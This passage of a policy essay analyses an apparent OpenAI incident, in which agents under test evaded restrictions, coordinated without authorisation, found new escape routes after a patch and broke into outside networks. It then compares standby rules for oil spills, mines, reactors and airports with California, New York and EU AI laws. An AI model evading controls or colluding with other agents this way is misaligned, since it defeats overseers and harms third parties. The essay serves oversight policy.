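OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening because its monitoring was poor. The software that read its models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The date in the table for its newer monitoring is the company's own estimate and, as explained earlier, is probably too favourable.

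But monitoring can't be the whole explanation, because people at OpenAI saw the behaviour in May and again in June. They had no rule for treating it as an emergency. IANS advisers recommend defining in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident and what staff must then do. OpenAI is now drawing up such triggers, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders on 27 June had found evidence of both.

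The role of unclear authority is harder to judge. OpenAI's plan to spell out who can pause and restart work suggests some confusion, but the on-call staff in June thought the test could continue and did not ask to stop it. More authority would have changed nothing unless they had also been more worried. The restart on 7 July is a better example of a problem with authority, because someone approved it without knowing what colleagues had learned ten days earlier.

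The earlier dates in the table also hold only if a stop would have lasted. When OpenAI closed the tests and fixed the flaw it knew about, the agents found another way out within two days. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, patched the software and restarted the test that Monday, the agents might have reached Hugging Face sooner. A stop would have helped only if OpenAI had kept the tests closed until it understood why the agents were cooperating.

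A shortage of staff looks like the weakest of the three explanations, since somebody answered every alert, even at weekends. One argument for larger teams is that tired or busy responders are more likely to accept a harmless explanation and move on, and OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts its staff were handling that Saturday. It is also possible that nobody had time to extend the monitoring to these tests. But the two employees who had asked for better monitoring said that executives refused because of release dates, which suggests that hurry was more of a factor than a lack of staff.

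Some of OpenAI's planned changes would make the number of staff matter even less. The company is building a tool to find and halt every test of a given kind across the company, and a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers a page quickly. Both would have been useful on 19 July, when staff began stopping the tests in the afternoon but did not fully block new ones until the next day. Someone would still have to check that the tools work, because an automatic shutdown at OpenAI has failed once since July.

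If the same few people on a dedicated team had handled both the alert on 27 June and the outage on 5 July, they would probably have recognised the message board and questioned the restart. On a rota, each incident may fall to whoever is on duty that week. A written record could help staff make the same connection and would cost less than a dedicated team, provided that on-call staff have time to log even the alerts they decide are harmless, and that someone reads the record before approving a restart.

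## Can rules keep standby capacity in place?

OpenAI set its own half-hour rule for severe alerts and could drop it in a quiet year without asking anyone. A law would make that harder. Alaska imposed binding requirements on Alyeska two weeks after the Exxon Valdez spill, and what followed shows what such rules can achieve and how they weaken over time.

### What Alaska demanded in 1989

On 7 April 1989 Dennis Kelso, head of Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), signed an emergency order that gave Alyeska 38 days to build a new response system. If Alyeska failed, the state could close the terminal. According to *Alaska's Oil Spill Response Planning Standard* (DeCola and Robertson, 2018), Alyeska had to keep at least 12 responders at the terminal at all hours, reserve its response equipment for spills and send two tugs with every loaded tanker. It also needed skimmers rated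 at 10,000 barrels an hour, and enough people and vessels to reach a spill of 10 million gallons in Prince William Sound within two hours.

Alyeska's planners knew of no American port with anything similar, so they borrowed from the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland. They delivered a plan on 1 May, two weeks early. It called for a dedicated crew of 48 and a trained supervisor on each escort vessel, so that someone could take charge at once. The cost, about $60 million a year, annoyed some oil executives.

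The new system's cost of $60 million a year was about 11 cents a barrel at the average rate of shipments since 1977. The Exxon Valdez cleanup cost $2.5 billion, enough to fund the system for 42 years. Studies for the Alaska Oil Spill Commission estimated that a spill of that size would happen once in 13 years without the system. At that rate, the system would pay for itself if it averted just under a third of the cleanup cost of each spill, even ignoring the damage to fishing and wildlife.

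Alaska had regulated spill response since 1977, and its early rules required equipment that could be working within 12 hours. But the commission found that DEC lacked the legal power to make companies meet their plans, and that the penalties for ignoring a plan during a spill were minor. The 1989 order threatened to stop the oil, which would have been a major cost to the owners, and it came while the public was furious. Cowper, the governor at the time, later told DeCola and Robertson that acting at the right moment can get results.

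In June 1990 Cowper signed a law that made the change permanent. It requires operators of the largest tankers to have enough resources in the region to contain or control, and clean up, a 300,000-barrel spill within 72 hours. Cowper had wanted them to plan for the spill of a full tanker's cargo, but the industry strongly opposed this, and the compromise was the volume of the Exxon Valdez spill, rounded up.

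### The system that followed

Alyeska's Ship Escort Response Vessel System (SERVS) still provides oil spill response in Prince William Sound. In the late 1990s it had 200 employees, a budget of around $60 million a year and contracts with 350 fishing boats, according to *Oil spill prevention and response*, a trade article. It now has about 400 boats under contract and trains their crews every year. It also keeps crews on duty around the clock, some on barges anchored in remote parts of the sound, much as a Coast Guard officer proposed in 1977.

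The next table uses figures from Alaska DEC's *30 Years after the Exxon Valdez* and from PWSRCAC's *Then & Now*, which marked the 35th anniversary. PWSRCAC is a citizens' council that monitors the terminal and the tankers.

| Equipment in the sound | March 1989 | 2019 | About 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming systems | 13 | over 120 | 90 |
| Boom | under 5 miles | over 50 miles | about 40 miles |
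| Storage for recovered oil | 12,000 barrels | nearly 850,000 barrels | about 880,000 barrels |

The drop in skimmers and boom since 2019 may not be the start of another decline. Alyeska changed contractors in 2018 and has brought in newer skimmers that pick up less water. The two sources may also count equipment differently. By PWSRCAC's figures, the smaller fleet can still recover more than 12 million gallons in 72 hours, which is about what the law requires.

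SERVS has not faced a spill on the scale of 1989, but it responded to a small one in May 1994, when 8,400 gallons escaped while the tanker Eastern Lion was loading. Oil reached a salmon hatchery before crews had placed the main boom there. The City of Valdez's *Comments Regarding Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's Public Scoping* (2020) quotes a consultant's report that managers had twice sent crews to place the boom and diverted them each time. So even a large dedicated team can leave an important job undone if nobody has set the order of tasks beforehand. Alyeska later placed boom and skiffs near the hatchery.

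In 1990 Congress added federal rules through the Oil Pollution Act, which raised companies' liability, phased out single-hulled tankers by 2015 and required ships to have response plans backed by contracts for people and equipment. A Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull would have cut the Exxon Valdez spill by 60% to 80%, far more than faster skimming could have. The long quiet record since 1989 is therefore better evidence for the prevention rules than for the standby crews.

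The Act required two escort tugs only for single-hulled tankers, so the rule would have lapsed as double hulls replaced them. PWSRCAC had campaigned since 2006 to keep it, and in 2010 Congress extended it to every loaded tanker. Alyeska funds the council under a contract that guarantees its independence. The council commissioned DeCola and Robertson's history, and Robertson once sat on its board, so their praise for the system is not neutral.

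### Whether Alaska's rules ask too much

In October 2019, 30 years after the spill, Alaska DEC's commissioner, Jason Brune, said in *DEC Seeks Input on Current Spill Prevention and Response Regulations* that he had heard from many Alaskans that response plans were "unnecessarily burdensome" without matching benefits. Bohrer's *State to look at oil spill plan requirements* reported a conservationist's warning that the review could weaken the rules. The City of Valdez told DEC that the rules had protected people for decades while oil companies kept making money, and urged it not to relax them merely because no disaster had happened recently.

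Two years later DEC proposed changes. Brune said he wanted to keep Alaska's high standards and end "administranglia", the paperwork that distracts companies from important things (Alaska DEC, *DEC Proposes Improvements to Spill Prevention and Contingency Plans*). PWSRCAC welcomed the clearer wording, but one of its main worries was that there would be fewer drills (PWSRCAC, *Changes proposed to Alaska's regulations on oil spill prevention and response*). When the revision was finished, the department noted in its replies to comments that commenters who brought up the cost of complying had given no specifics (Alaska DEC, 2023).

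The new rules took effect in February 2023. PWSRCAC's *ADEC releases final ruling for Alaska's oil spill prevention and response plans* explains that they require at least one exercise every five years and cap any others at one a year. The old rules allowed up to two a year. DEC also stopped requiring that anyone notify the citizens' councils when a plan was open for review. The 300,000-barrel standard remains because it is in a statute that DEC can't change. But DEC weakened the requirements that help outsiders judge whether a company could meet that standard, and few people would notice the loss in a year without a major spill. Alyeska still holds many more drills than the minimum, but this is partly a voluntary commitment.

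### Mines, reactors and runways

Congress passed the MINER Act in 2006, after 12 men died in the Sago coal mine in West Virginia. Under the act, an underground coal mine's operator must provide two certified rescue teams, each stationed within an hour's drive. Federal rules put five members and an alternate on each team and require 96 hours of training a year. Team members must also compete in two rescue contests a year, where judges watch them respond to a simulated disaster.

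The law requires mines to have rescue teams, but many team members are miners who do this duty alongside their ordinary jobs. Training 12 people for 96 hours each takes 1,152 hours a year, about two-thirds of one full-time job. Mine operators pay for the teams and may use their own staff, share teams with other mines or hire a contractor. Federal inspectors check the teams' training and equipment.

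The number of lives the Act has saved is hard to estimate. At Sago, rescuers didn't enter the mine until about 11 hours after the explosion, partly because gas readings showed it was dangerous to go in, and a shorter drive wouldn't have removed that danger. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 men, most of them before any team could have reached them. The contests and training records are good evidence that the teams exist and practise. Alaska could not establish as much about Alyeska in 1988.

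American nuclear plants must staff every shift for the first stage of an accident and have more people on call. Operators have 15 minutes to recognise and declare an emergency, and another 15 to tell state and local officials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades a major exercise at each plant every two years. In 2011 it required owners to show that nobody with an emergency role on a shift had other duties that would keep them from performing that role in time. That rule addresses the conflict that delayed Alyeska's crew in 1986, when responders left a spill to dock two ships.

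Airports have the simplest test. At least one fire engine must reach the midpoint of the farthest runway that airlines use and start spraying within three minutes of the alarm. Inspectors can time the response. If a required engine breaks down and the airport can't replace it within 48 hours, the airport must restrict flights to aircraft that its remaining equipment can serve.

| Place | People | Time limit | Who pays | Main check |
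|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valdez, 1989 order | at least 12 at all hours | 2 hours to reach a spill | Alyeska's owners | state approval, backed by closure |
| Underground coal mines | two teams of five, plus alternates | one hour's drive | mine operators | inspections and contests |
| Nuclear plants | minimum crew on each shift, others on call | 15 minutes to declare an emergency | plant owners | graded exercises |
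| Airports with airline service | enough to crew the required engines | 3 minutes for the first engine | airports, with federal grants | timed drills |

There is little evidence that standby rules reduce deaths at reactors and airports, because serious accidents are rare. But inspectors can time whether an airport fire engine arrives within three minutes, and they could similarly time how quickly an AI developer halts a training run.

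### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists developers' four main duties: to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

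The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to describe in a framework how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and then to do as they have described. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. This is the closest the law comes to regulating emergency response. It doesn't set a number of responders or a response time, or require drills, so a company could comply by writing that staff with other jobs will respond when available.

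New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. They must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

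The Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules. The department already requires banks and insurers to employ or contract enough qualified cybersecurity staff and to test their incident-response plans every year. If its new powers extend that far, it could require the same of AI developers without new legislation.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. A voluntary code of practice explains the duties in more detail. Companies that sign it promise to make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious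 cybersecurity breach is five days.

The code is the only one of these texts that describes resources in terms a responder would recognise. Signatories agree to give those responsible for managing risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and to assign resources to incidents according to their severity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The word "appropriate" doesn't commit a signatory to having 12 people at all hours, but a regulator could at least ask one with three people to explain why it thinks that is enough.

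| Rule | First report due | Response plan | Staff or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | large developers must publish one and follow it | none specified |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | large developers must publish one and follow it | none specified |
| EU AI Act | without undue delay | no separate plan, but must report possible corrective measures | none specified for response |
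| EU code (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days | processes for tracking and reporting incidents | "appropriate" resources |

OpenAI's response in July 2026 would have met all of these deadlines, because they start only when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days after its alert.

California's law may not have required a report. It defines a critical incident mainly by deaths, injuries or harm on the scale of $1 billion. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue about whether the July agents qualified. The EU's duties apply to models a company puts on the European market, but OpenAI was using the main July model only for internal research. A law meant to preserve standby capacity would also need to cover near misses and internal models.

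The state laws may not last. Wiley's lawyers note that New York's standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Congress could replace both states' reporting duties with weaker or stronger ones.

### Objections to a staffing rule

The most common complaint is that companies will meet such rules only on paper, as Alyeska did. Dan Lawn, the state official in Valdez, wrote in the 1980s that Alyeska's plan probably satisfied the regulations on paper but that the company had never shown it could recover oil at the rates it claimed. The 1990 law has the same weakness, because it sets a planning standard. A company must show in its plan that it has the equipment to clean up 300,000 barrels, but it doesn't break the law if the equipment recovers less in a real spill.

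The assumptions in a plan can therefore matter more than the equipment. DeCola and Robertson put the skimmers in the sound at a combined rating of 60,000 barrels an hour. Legislators in 1990 heard estimates based on working 12 hours a day at 30% of a skimmer's rating. Over 72 hours the fleet would then recover

60,000 × 0.30 × 36 = 648,000 barrels,

more than twice the requirement. At the 10% that skimmers managed in 1989, the same fleet would recover 216,000 barrels and fall short, even if every skimmer were working from the first hour. Industry experts made much the same point while the law was being written.

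Rules are worth having even if some companies comply only on paper, though that risk is a good reason to test performance. Alaska's planning standard still increased the amount of oil-spill boom in Prince William Sound roughly tenfold. An AI rule should specify something an inspector can time, such as how long it takes to halt a run after a page at 3 a.m.

A second worry is that a standby team would cost small developers too much. A developer just above California's threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend 1.8% of its revenue on the hypothetical $9 million team. One with $20 million in revenue would spend 45%, and might stop training large models or relocate. The MINER Act reduces this burden for small mines by letting them share teams. A small AI developer could likewise pay a shared team for most of its incident response, though it would still need its own staff to halt a run. Exempting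 small developers altogether would be a mistake if their models are as capable as those of large developers, because an agent can break into another company's network regardless of its developer's revenue.

Rules can also lock companies into one way of organising incident response. If a law had required 15 people on shift in 2026, companies might still have to pay for them in 2030, even if software could by then contain incidents in seconds. Alaska's experience suggests a partial solution. The emergency order specified numbers of people and feet of boom, but the law that followed set a volume of oil and a deadline, which let Alyeska replace old skimmers with fewer, better ones. AI incidents have no agreed measure comparable to barrels of oil. The time taken to find and stop every copy of a model is a reasonable candidate, since OpenAI was still finding copies ten days after its July alert.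 Legislators could limit that time and leave staffing to the company, while requiring that one person with authority to stop things be reachable at any hour.

Regulators' own budgets can also shrink in quiet years. Alaska had between 123 and 129 active spill plans in each year from 2018 to 2023, and *Alaska Jurisdictional Update* (Larson, 2023) counts 332 exercises and inspections over those six years, or about one per plan every 2.3 years. The yearly number ranged from 32 to 84 and was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic probably stopped many visits. DEC had three staff in Valdez in 1989 and four in 2019, so the state's presence there grew far less than Alyeska's.

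Charging the industry helps keep standby capacity in place, but it matters how the charge is calculated. In the late 1990s Alaska charged oil companies 3 cents a barrel for the state's preparedness work and 2 cents for an emergency fund. By the early 2020s the pipeline carried only about a quarter as much oil as at its peak in 1988. Revenue from a per-barrel charge falls with the volume of oil, although one wrecked tanker would do as much harm as before. New York's approach looks sturdier. The state will divide the cost of its new AI office among large developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office's income therefore need not fall when business is slow, although legislators can still decide that it needs less.

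### Safeguards against quiet cuts

Unannounced drills are the most useful safeguard for their price. The Oil Pollution Act lets federal officials test spill responders without notice. Exercises expose faults that inspecting a plan would not. Starting in about 2003, several towlines on SERVS tugs snapped during training, and the tug operator worked with the manufacturer to fix the problem before a drifting tanker needed a tow. At an AI developer, an inspector could page the on-call responder at night and ask them to halt a harmless practice run. Stopping a real training run would be a more convincing drill, but so expensive that companies would fight it.

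Pooling has worked at Valdez, where every company shipping oil from the pipeline must use SERVS, so none can save money by buying a weaker service. AI developers could pool investigators in the same way, but a law should limit how many companies each team may promise to serve, in case all those companies call at once.

If AI developers published their response times, customers, insurers and journalists could notice a decline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes how often each plant's staff classify emergencies correctly and on time in drills and real events, and it increases its scrutiny of a plant that falls below 90%. But a company that publishes its average response time for real incidents can improve the figure by classifying fewer events as incidents. The published figures should therefore come from drills that an outsider starts, and they should include the pages that staff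 missed.

Under another NRC rule, a plant's owner may change its emergency plan without permission only if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. An owner who wants to make cuts therefore has to justify them, whether or not there has been a recent accident. The rule may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations.

No AI law described here requires a company to give notice before it cuts its incident-response staff. California's law comes closest. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But this notice comes after the change, and a company that never mentioned its response team in the framework can disband the team without publishing anything, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

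A better version would require the company to give the regulator 60 days' notice, along with the latest drill results and the name of whoever will take over each duty. The company could still make the change, but the delay would give the regulator time to test the new arrangement while the old team was still there as backup. Outside evaluators of the kind Dario Amodei has proposed could also report when a team has shrunk, much as PWSRCAC watches Alyeska, provided the company can't remove them for doing so.

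A rule that requires companies to give notice of cuts to standby staff has a loophole, because a company can shrink its team without announcing anything by not replacing responders who resign. The trigger for notice should be the number of hours in a month when a required position was unstaffed, which duty rosters already record.
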